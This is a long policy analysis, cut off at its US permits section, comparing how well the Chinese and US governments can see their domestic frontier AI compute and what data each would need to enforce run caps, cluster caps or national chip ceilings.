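# Whether Beijing or Washington has better visibility into its own frontier AI compute

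## The question, the terms and the agencies involved

Training the most capable AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialized chips working together in large data centers for weeks or months. The chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and can't be copied the way software can. People who want governments to be able to limit advanced AI therefore often propose restricting the chips or what companies may do with them. To do this, a government would first need to know where the chips are, who controls them and what they are being used for. The Chinese and US federal governments matter most here because their countries together have roughly four-fifths of the world's AI computing power.

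It is not obvious whether Beijing or Washington knows more about its own share of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese state is much more intrusive. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by a research group that tracks the AI industry, estimates that China has only about a tenth of the total and that smugglers may have brought in around a third of that. The United States has more than seven-tenths, and Washington keeps no standing register of it. The closest thing is a yearly survey of data centers that the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed on November 27, 2026. It would cover electricity use, which is much easier to ask about than computation. The EIA proposed the survey because no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centers use, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey*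 (2026).

### Compute, chips and training runs

"Compute" means the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The word can refer to either the speed of hardware, measured in operations per second, or the total work done, measured in operations, and a law has to specify which. An operation is a single arithmetic step by a chip, such as one multiplication, and is often called a FLOP in the technical literature.

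An AI chip is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's data center GPUs are the most common, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative. One chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts usually count them in "H100-equivalents", a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022.

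A cluster is a set of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A training run is the continuous job in which a developer produces a model from data. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. A compute cap is a legal limit on compute, which could apply to each training run, each cluster or a whole country.

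A rough calculation connects these terms. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) in a number format common in training. Suppose a developer links 100,000 of them and gets 40% of that speed in practice, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The cluster then performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in 29 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, used 10^26 operations as its reporting threshold for training runs. Half as many chips would take 58 days to reach it. So a cap on clusters and a cap on training runs restrict different things, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

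### How much compute each country has

The best recent national figures are based on customs records. On October 27, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. This method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, which turns bare silicon into a usable part, so their shipments appear in trade data. The gap seems to be widening. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same release, put the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. It also put China's share at about 18% by number of chips, compared with 10% by computing power, because so many of the chips in China are weaker models.

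An older Epoch AI estimate, as of May 2025, put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters in the United States and 15% in China. The newer 10% figure doesn't show that China's share has fallen, because the older estimate came from a list of individual clusters that researchers had identified, while the newer one is based on tracking chips through customs.

China's share is lower still when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which probably explains much of the difference. Stanford HAI's AI Index (2026) put the world's total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to 5% of that total brings China's share to about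 9%, close to the customs figure. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the agreement could be partly luck.

All of these are outsiders' estimates, and they are weakest for China. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare national AI industries. They treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, citing the opacity of China's computing infrastructure, and left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

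Counts of compute also go out of date fast. Josh You of Epoch AI found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same pace, even a perfect count would leave out 60% of the compute that exists a year later.

There are only a few companies to watch in each country. No official list of frontier developers exists, but the United States has about five: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon have the hardware to join them. Epoch AI has studied the finances of six leading Chinese AI firms, and probably about that many Chinese companies could attempt a frontier training run, though the number depends on how far behind the leaders a company can be and still count as frontier. American companies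 are spending far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in one year, according to the think tank Brookings, compared with just over $53 billion over three years for Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies. The gap in hardware is also large. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's big AI sites, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

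### What a government might know, order or prove

Visibility here means what a government knows, or could find out within weeks, about the compute under its jurisdiction. It can be divided into four layers: sites, chips, users and training runs. The site layer covers the data centers, including their locations and power supplies. The chip layer covers how many AI chips each site holds, which models they are and who owns them. The user layer covers which companies run work on the chips, and the training-run layer covers what those companies are computing and how much.

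A government can know one layer well and the next hardly at all. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centers in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but many of these house ordinary business servers, so a government with a full list of sites would still know little about AI chips. Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to know who uses it. Epoch AI warns users of its ownership data that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets its from Google and Amazon.

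Training runs are the hardest layer to see from outside. The run in the calculation above would occupy 100,000 chips out of a world stock of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.6%. The rest are used for other work, such as answering customers' requests. Epoch AI found that the top frontier developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, so most of the rest is probably outside their operations. A government could therefore know its national total exactly and still not know whether anyone was breaking a cap on training runs.

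Authority is what a government can order, regardless of what it knows. Washington can read Microsoft's quarterly accounts like anyone else, but that doesn't give it the power to stop a training run on Microsoft's servers. Beijing could probably shut down any cluster in China within days, even one it had just learned about.

Proof means what a government can show to a rival that does not trust it. Even if Chinese planners had an exact count of every AI chip in the country, the Federal Reserve's staff would still have had to treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds, because nobody outside China could check the count. Washington has also withheld information, finalizing a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Turning knowledge into proof requires verification,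 which means checking a declaration against evidence that the declaring party does not control.

### The agencies

No agency in Beijing or Washington has tracking training runs as its main job. The agencies involved each monitor something related, for reasons that mostly predate the current interest in compute.

In Washington, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls and surveys American industry. Its principal powers come from a 2018 law that covers exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) sets out. These categories do not include a domestic sale, such as a chip that Nvidia sells to Microsoft for a building in Iowa. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, aimed at Chinese customers who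 rent computing power in third countries. According to a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule creates a license requirement for data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule should help BIS learn who uses American chips abroad, but it adds little to what BIS knows about compute in the United States.

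The EIA collects energy statistics and has no role in regulating AI. Its proposed survey would go to about 1,400 data centers with a design capacity of 1 megawatt or more, enough for several hundred AI chips. Voltgrid News notes that the proposal does not specify whether answering would be mandatory, and that the agency would publish only aggregates. The first round, in 2027, would cover 2026, a long lag at the growth rates above. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), another Taiwanese report, describes a bill, passed by Congress on December 1, 2026, that requires the EIA to add computing sites to one of its existing forms. It also describes a federal decision that requires utilities to report customers of 50 megawatts or more to a roster of large loads. Washington may therefore soon have something like a register of sites, though one organized around the needs of the power grid.

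The Commerce Department's AI testing center, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now CAISSI. The new name includes "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. The center assesses the safety of AI models, which puts it closer to the developers than BIS or the EIA, but it is small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

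China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), oversees large investment projects and their energy use, partly through its provincial counterparts, so officials should learn of a big data center before construction begins. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) licenses the companies that operate data centers and sell cloud services, and it publishes national totals for computing power. These roles give the two agencies information about data center sites and the companies that run them.

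The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, registers algorithms and generative AI services. This brings it into contact with developers, but typically after the training run is over, when a product is close to public release.

The Communist Party has its own channels for getting information, alongside the ministries. It keeps branches inside private companies as well as state ones, it controls senior appointments at the state-owned telecom operators, and its officials can call in a founder for a conversation that leaves no public record. It is very hard for outsiders to judge how much information about compute the Party gets this way.

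### Two intuitions

Many people's first intuition is that Beijing has better visibility, because an authoritarian state sees everything. A Chinese company cannot put up a large data center without project approvals, a power connection and an operating license, and it has no independent court to turn to if officials ask for more. Even smuggled chips may be visible to Beijing. The smugglers are breaking American law, so a buyer has a strong reason to hide the chips from Washington and a much weaker one to hide them from Beijing. Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that Chinese customs had recorded far more servers arriving from Malaysia than Malaysia had recorded sending, which suggests that China's own records include some of the smuggled chips.

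Beijing may lack information about compute that it has the power to demand. A state can collect forms from every data center in the country without asking how many operations went into a particular model. Local officials who want credit for a computing project have little reason to report that half its racks are empty. The Party's reach into companies was built for political control, so it may be poorly suited to technical accounting.

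The second intuition is that the American industry is easier to see. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. All five are listed companies (Google through its parent, Alphabet) that report their spending to investors every quarter, and analysts and journalists follow their building sites closely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes how much an outside group can reconstruct from earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and the press. The argument is that if researchers without legal powers can learn this much, a government that can summon the five chief executives should be able to learn more.

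When the Federal Reserve's staff wanted figures on AI clusters, they took them from Epoch AI rather than from a government source. Company accounts are in dollars, and they are much better evidence about sites and chips than about users or training runs. To learn about those, Washington needs either the legal power to ask or companies willing to tell it. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

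## Choosing what to cap and working out what must be known

How much a government has to know depends on what it decides to limit. To limit the size of each training run, it has to know what developers are computing. To limit the size of clusters, it can mostly rely on information about buildings, chips and cables. To cap the national stock of AI chips, it might need only an accurate count of them. But the limits that require less information also restrict more activity that nobody is worried about.

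### Three designs

A run cap sets the most operations a developer may use to produce one model. It targets what its supporters fear most, a single model far more capable than earlier ones, and doesn't restrict companies that only use AI chips to serve customers. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a strict version in which governments would ban runs above the cap, move all clusters over a certain size into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that makes the cap easier to evade. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants to restrict training because restricting use is much harder. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

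A run cap does not limit the number of runs. Lee (2025) calculated that the largest data center of late 2025 could do more than 20 training runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Lee expected one Microsoft site to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, and each of those runs could be legal. The law would also have to define a single run. If a developer trains a model and then trains it further to reason better, a rule that counts the two stages separately would let the developer split a large run into two legal ones. To enforce a run cap, a government needs all four layers: sites, chips and users to be sure it has found every large run, and training runs to know how large each one is.

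A cluster cap limits how much processing power anyone may connect, and therefore how fast a developer can train. It doesn't limit the total compute used in a training run, because a developer can train for longer. Epoch AI found that longer training times have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A developer might also spread one run over several permitted clusters. A company that serves millions of customers from a cluster above the cap would have to break it up, even if it never trained a model.

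The government would need the site and chip layers and details of how the chips connect. It would need the user layer only to catch one company using several clusters as one, and it wouldn't need to know what the chips are computing. The size of the limit matters a lot because small sites are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per cluster is about ten times that size.

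A stock ceiling limits all the AI chips in a country, so it restricts experiments, training and serving customers together. Much of the burden would fall on companies that train nothing near the frontier. Even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The ceiling also would not stop a developer from using a large share of the permitted chips for one training run.

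This design mainly requires knowledge of the chip layer, plus enough knowledge of sites to check the count, but it also needs a good unit of measurement. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. A ceiling set in operations per second would miss much of that improvement, some of which comes from better memory and faster links between chips. Few proposals take this approach. Of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two would cap chip production, the closest item on their list to a ceiling.

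### A cap of 10^27 operations

Suppose a government bans training runs above 10^27 operations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The number of chips a developer needs to reach the cap is the cap divided by the product of each chip's rated speed, the fraction of that speed the developer gets in practice, and the length of the run in seconds.

Nvidia's GB300 system is a reasonable starting point. Nvidia lists 360 × 10^15 operations per second for a rack of 72 chips, or 5 × 10^15 per chip, using the 16-bit numbers common in training. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications, but developers rarely train that way. Without it, Lockwood gives 2.5 × 10^15 per chip. At 40% use, each chip delivers 10^15 operations per second, so reaching the cap takes 10^12 chip-seconds. A run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would therefore need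 about 116,000 chips. Each chip draws up to 1.4 kilowatts. Assuming 2 kilowatts per chip to include its share of the server and cooling, the run needs about 230 megawatts.

This cap is close to the current frontier. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, which would exceed the cap. Outsiders can't determine whether it did. For several models whose developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI had to infer training compute from the models' performance.

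Huawei's chips are slower. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 300 × 10^15 operations per second for a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, or about 0.8 × 10^15 per chip. At 40% of that speed, a developer would need about 360,000 chips for 100 days. The 384-chip system draws about 560 kilowatts, according to heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*, so the run would draw around 530 megawatts, not counting the power needed to cool the building.

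The newer Ascend 950DT hardly changes this. According to Huawei, a server with eight of them performs 3.40 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit and 6.43 × 10^15 in 8-bit, so each chip reaches 0.8 × 10^15 only in 8-bit. In 16-bit, the developer would need about 680,000 chips.

The figure of 360,000 is more likely too low than too high. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to lag further in practice than on paper, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. At 30% utilization, the number of chips needed rises to 480,000. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that Huawei cut the 910C's specifications to match its predecessor's, which would roughly double the number needed.

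Such a run would also use up much of China's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, but half of these are a model designed for running AI systems. Only about 430,000 are 910Cs and 320,000 are 950DTs. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* describes a planned Huawei cluster of over 520,000 950DTs. It could reach the cap in about 55 days using 8-bit numbers, but building it would take more than a year's output of 950DTs at the 2026 rate. Beijing would have trouble overlooking a run like that. A developer with smuggled GB300s could do the same run with a third as many chips and less than half the power.

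The number of chips needed to reach a cap also depends on the length of the numbers they process. NVIDIA rates its new Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit, and fits 40,000 of them into 100 megawatts. If a developer still got 40% of the rated speed, reaching the cap in 100 days would take 72,000 chips and 180 megawatts in 16-bit, but only 16,500 chips and 41 megawatts in 8-bit. Some developers, including China's DeepSeek, already train partly in 8-bit. So if a law counts every operation equally, a site with 16,500 chips could do in 100 days what the drafters thought would take 116,000. US export rules handle this by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers, and a cap could do the same.

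A stock ceiling would not prevent a run of this size. The 116,000 GB300s equal about 290,000 H100s. China's current stock of roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents could support about six such runs at once, and the American stock about 40.

### Why run and cluster thresholds do not line up

Any cluster can eventually exceed a cap on training runs, because its operations add up over time. The 2023 order had a threshold for clusters as well as for runs, set at 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The 100,000 H100s in the earlier calculation, which took 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, are exactly at that cluster threshold. The table extends the calculation to other cluster sizes, again at 40% use.

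| Cluster's rated speed (operations per second) | Equivalent in H100s | Time to 10^26 operations | Time to 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^19 | 20,000 | 145 days | 4 years |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 2.9 × 10^20 (the example) | 290,000 | 10 days | 100 days |
| 1.5 × 10^21 (Colossus 2) | 1,500,000 | 2 days | 19 days |

A company with 20,000 H100s is far below the cluster threshold and can still pass 10^26 operations in under five months. The cluster and training-run figures in other proposals match each other even less well. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites 10^20 operations per second for clusters and 10^25 operations as an initial ceiling on runs. A cluster of that size could reach that ceiling in less than three days, and one a tenth as large could reach it in a month.

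To make the two thresholds agree, a government has to assume a maximum length for a run. If it assumes 100 days, the cluster threshold that goes with 10^27 is 2.9 × 10^20. If developers are willing to wait 200 days, the cluster threshold has to be half that. A large cluster may never do any large training runs, because its owner uses it to serve customers. A cluster threshold is therefore better for deciding where to look than for replacing a run cap.

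The table also shows how differently the same cap would apply in the two countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in November 2026. At 40% utilization, the site alone would take nearly a year to reach 10^27 FLOP, or about nine months with a building due to open in late December, while Colossus 2 would take 19 days.

### Why a fixed number ages

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. At that pace, a developer goes from half of a cap to twice the cap in less than a year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. This growth means more paperwork if crossing the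 threshold only triggers a report, but a ban would forbid something that dozens of companies want to do.

Better algorithms create pressure to lower the cap, because developers can train more capable models with the same number of operations. The rate of improvement is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a halving time of two months.

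These estimates have very different consequences for a model that requires the full 10^27 operations today. After two years of threefold annual progress, a developer could match it with about 13,000 GB300s running for 100 days. At 60-fold, 32 chips would be enough, too few for any inspector to find. The high estimate is less solid because it depends on weights assigned by judgment. But a cap would have to keep later models from matching earlier ones, and the high estimate measures how much less compute they need to do so. Barnett concludes that a government wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well.

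Developers have also changed where they use compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that OpenAI focused on post-training, the stage after the main training run on text, and used a smaller model. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it toward the attempts that scored well. Generating the attempts can take most of the operations, and on the chips it looks much like answering customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training recipes. A cap that leaves out experiments and reinforcement learning is easy to get around, but including them requires much more detailed records.

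Running a finished model for longer, which is called inference, can also make it more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes obligations on inference. Barnett suggests that this gap may matter less if dangerous amounts of inference need large clusters that a government already monitors.

### The case for counting operations

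Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of this but argue that other yardsticks are worse. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers have to plan compute in advance but often learn what a model can do only after training it, when someone could already steal or misuse it. Ansari adds that large training runs are detectable because they need buildings and power, that governments can deny access to chips, and that operations can be counted. The chip supply chain is also very concentrated, with one to three companies at many steps by Belfield's count, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

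A cap could instead be set in dollars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that a vetoed state bill used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. But the compute that a dollar buys has been growing by 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed dollar limit would allow about three times as many operations after three years. The California report treats any useful threshold as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

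Critics reply that compute is a poor measure of danger. Transformer reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model had used, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. *Beyond Training* also lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference.

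The usual response is to combine the threshold with tests of what models can do, and to let regulators change the number quickly. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. This works well for a reporting rule, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to complete some forms and a test. It is less convincing for a cap, which would also block harmless training runs, while regulators might overlook a dangerous model just under the threshold. A government with a cap would therefore need to test the strongest legal models regularly to check whether the cap was still low enough.

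### What a capping government has to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers are using large-scale compute as declared, and that there are no undeclared uses at known or hidden data centers. The 10^27 example gives a rough idea of how precise each check has to be.

A government can't rule out a secret run if its count of chips could be wrong by 290,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2.4% of the American stock but 17% of China's, so Washington needs a much more accurate count than Beijing to exclude the same violation. Both percentages halve if the developer trains in 8-bit. The low end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is also 290,000, enough for one run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips worldwide have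 no known owner.

The acceptable delay in reporting also varies. If the American stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows by 2.4% in about nine days, so even a quarterly count would be too infrequent and Washington would need to track shipments as they happen. China's stock could take about two months to grow by 17%, even at the same rate. Sites change more slowly, since Epoch AI finds that the largest take about two years to build. Runs change fastest, and one on Colossus 2 could go from half the cap to the full cap in under ten days.

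The tolerances in this checklist are approximate and apply to a cap of 10^27. A lower cap would tighten nearly all of them.

| What the government must know | Which design needs it | Accuracy | Tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, operator and power supply of large sites | All three | Every site above 10 megawatts, with power to within about 20% | Months, if notice comes before the site opens |
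| Number, type and location of AI chips, including new deliveries and retirements | All three | Total error below 290,000 H100-equivalents | About a week in the United States, two months in China |
| Network links within and between buildings | Run cap and cluster cap | Enough to tell which chips can work on one job | None: before the cluster starts work |
| Who controls each large block of chips, including tenants | Run cap, and cluster cap where one company may use several clusters | Every user with more than 10,000 chips, counting affiliates together | Two weeks |
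| Planned runs, with expected operations and number format | Run cap | Within a factor of two | None: before the run starts |
| Operations spent so far on each large run, including earlier models it builds on and reinforcement learning | Run cap | Within a factor of two if inspectors step in at half the cap, and within 10% near the cap | Under ten days |
| Chip time at large sites that no declared job explains | Run cap | Less than one run's worth, or 280 million GB300 chip-hours | One month |
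| What the strongest legal models can do, and how quickly algorithms are improving | All three, to set the level | Good enough to distinguish threefold from 60-fold progress a year | Six months at threefold, two months at 60-fold |

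## Finding the data centers: permits, power and official counts

The training run in the earlier example needed 116,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and 230 megawatts. A site of that size uses about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 190,000 American homes, so anyone building one has to deal with officials and, usually, a power company. Such a site generates plenty of paperwork in both countries, but different parties hold it in each.

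| Country | Record | Who holds it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Project registration | Local NDRC office, through a national online system | Location, scale of construction, investment |
| China | Energy review | Provincial NDRC office, for a site this large | Expected electricity use and efficiency |
| China | Grid connection | State-owned grid company | Power |
| China | Operating license | MIIT or its provincial branch | The company and its services |
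| United States | Zoning and building permits | County or city | Floor space, height, noise |
| United States | Utility connection | Utility and regional grid operator | Power |
| United States | Air permit | State or local air agency | Number and size of generators or turbines |
| United States | Securities filings | Federal securities regulator | Spending, rarely by site |

None of these records normally includes the number of chips. Power is the closest substitute, but the compute each megawatt supports depends on the chip. Epoch AI expects Huawei's site in Horinger to provide 104,000 H100-equivalents from 216 megawatts by late December 2026. At that rate, 230 megawatts would provide about 110,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei chips, compared with 290,000 with GB300s. An official who knew only the power supply could be wrong about the compute by a factor of 2.6.

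### Permits in China

Beijing's main advantage is early notice, because a developer has to register the project and pass the energy review before construction starts. China's 2023 rules exempted only low-energy projects, with a limit of 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Running around the clock, a 0.6-megawatt site would exceed that limit, and the 230-megawatt site would use about 400 times the limit.

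The operating license is of limited use for finding data centers. It applies to companies that sell data center or cloud services to others, so a developer that trains only on its own chips in its own building may not need one. The big Chinese cloud companies all have licenses, but a company's license doesn't list all its sites.

Early notice also doesn't guarantee that anyone in Beijing adds up the local files in time. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarizes Reuters reporting from 2025, reports that local governments rushed to build data centers, assuming that state-owned companies and government agencies would buy the computing power. Many ended up idle or running at 20% to 30% of capacity. Developers scrapped more than 100 projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

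The NDRC responded by reviewing the whole sector. It banned small computing projects funded by local authorities and began to look for purchase contracts and minimum levels of use before approving new projects. MIIT has its own campaign to improve computing infrastructure, and a CSET translator's note lists reducing overcapacity among the campaign's aims. The new checks should improve Beijing's visibility, because a purchase contract names a customer. But the NDRC already had the power to examine these projects before construction, and it tightened the rules only after the glut appeared.

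Low use also makes electricity use harder to interpret. A site built for 230 megawatts may draw far less while most of its servers sit idle, so a grid company that looks only at the meter would underestimate the site's capacity. Its draw would rise sharply when a large training run began.

### Are China's official totals a count or an estimate?

China publishes a national total for AI computing power, but the United States does not. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* attributes the lack of a US total to private ownership and inconsistent measurement. This difference appears to be strong evidence that Beijing knows more.

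Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister at MIIT, put China's intelligent computing capacity at 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). This is the most cited figure, and one exaflop is 10^18 operations per second. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, so reported capacity grew 2.4-fold in nine months.

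Two other totals come from the National Data Administration, an agency under the NDRC. CCPIT (2026), a Chinese trade promotion body, reports the end-of-2025 total, and *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS* reports the July 2026 total. At 16-bit precision, each exaflop equals about 1,000 H100s.

| Date | Official AI total (exaflops) | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
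| June 2025 | 788 | 0.8 million |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.9 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million |

The official totals for the end of 2025 and March 2026 are believable because they are close to the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that outside estimates imply. Some of that agreement may be coincidence, because the official total probably includes weaker and older chips that Epoch AI leaves out, and it is unclear how many smuggled chips Chinese officials count.

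The Star's headline makes China's total of 1,882 exaflops look much stranger than it is by comparing it with the Chinese machines on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses a more demanding number format, in which the total would fall to between 120 and 230 exaflops. China has also stopped submitting its best machines to the ranking.

The reported growth of 802 exaflops between June and December 2025 is harder to believe. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and rates each at 0.76 of an H100. Together, those chips provide about 690 exaflops, less than the reported growth in half a year. Imports and other Chinese chips could account for the rest, but at least part of the rise may come from officials counting more of the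 computing capacity that already existed. According to Tao, the market research firm IDC had forecast 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025. The official figure was about 50% higher.

The older Chinese method was to estimate computing power from server shipments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, publishes these estimates in white papers. For each of the past six years, CAICT multiplies the number of servers shipped by the average speed of a server that year, then adds up the results, with a separate calculation for AI servers. One white paper, translated by CSET, put China's total at 135 exaflops in 2020, up 55% in a year, with AI computing making up more than 40%. This method can give a reasonable national total, but it can't locate individual data centers. It also assumes that every server stays in use for exactly six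 years.

The older and newer figures aren't directly comparable either, because they use different numerical precision. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a national target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured at 32-bit precision, while recent AI totals use 16-bit. An AI chip can be more than ten times as fast at 16-bit.

It is unclear how much MIIT's recent totals still depend on shipments. Officials also have provincial counts they could use. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 284 operating data centers in the province at the end of 2025, with 65.5 exaflops for AI. That is only 4% of the national total, which seems low for a province that ranks second on a national index of computing power. The province may use a different number format, or much of the national capacity may be in a few hubs elsewhere. Without a common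 format, nobody outside the government can check whether the provincial figures add up to the national total.

Chinese officials nevertheless know about many more sites than foreign lists include. Stanford HAI's count implies that no country except the United States has more than about 540 data centers. Hanso reports that China had 633 in 2023, counting only large and hyperscale ones.

### The national computing platform

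Beijing's best chance of replacing estimates with measurements is a platform that monitors data centers across the country and directs work to them. MIIT began exploring a version of this with the three state-owned telecom operators in 2025, mainly to sell unused capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The operators have to combine data centers that use Nvidia chips with others that use Huawei's, and software written for one company's chips doesn't run on the other's without changes.

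CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that a national monitoring and dispatch platform had connected 1,370 exaflops by the end of March 2026, or 73% of the official total. By July, 1,450 of 2,450 exaflops were connected, or 59%. If both figures describe the same platform, China added about 570 exaflops in four months but connected only 80 more.

For the connected data centers, officials should be able to see capacity and probably how much of it is free. No American agency has this much information. But the platform helps data centers with spare capacity, such as half-empty ones in western provinces, find customers, so it is least attractive to the companies that matter most for a cap. A frontier developer that uses all its chips has nothing to sell, and joining would expose its plans. Beijing could order it to connect anyway, which would show how busy the chips were but not necessarily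 whether they were training a model or serving customers.

### Permits in the United States

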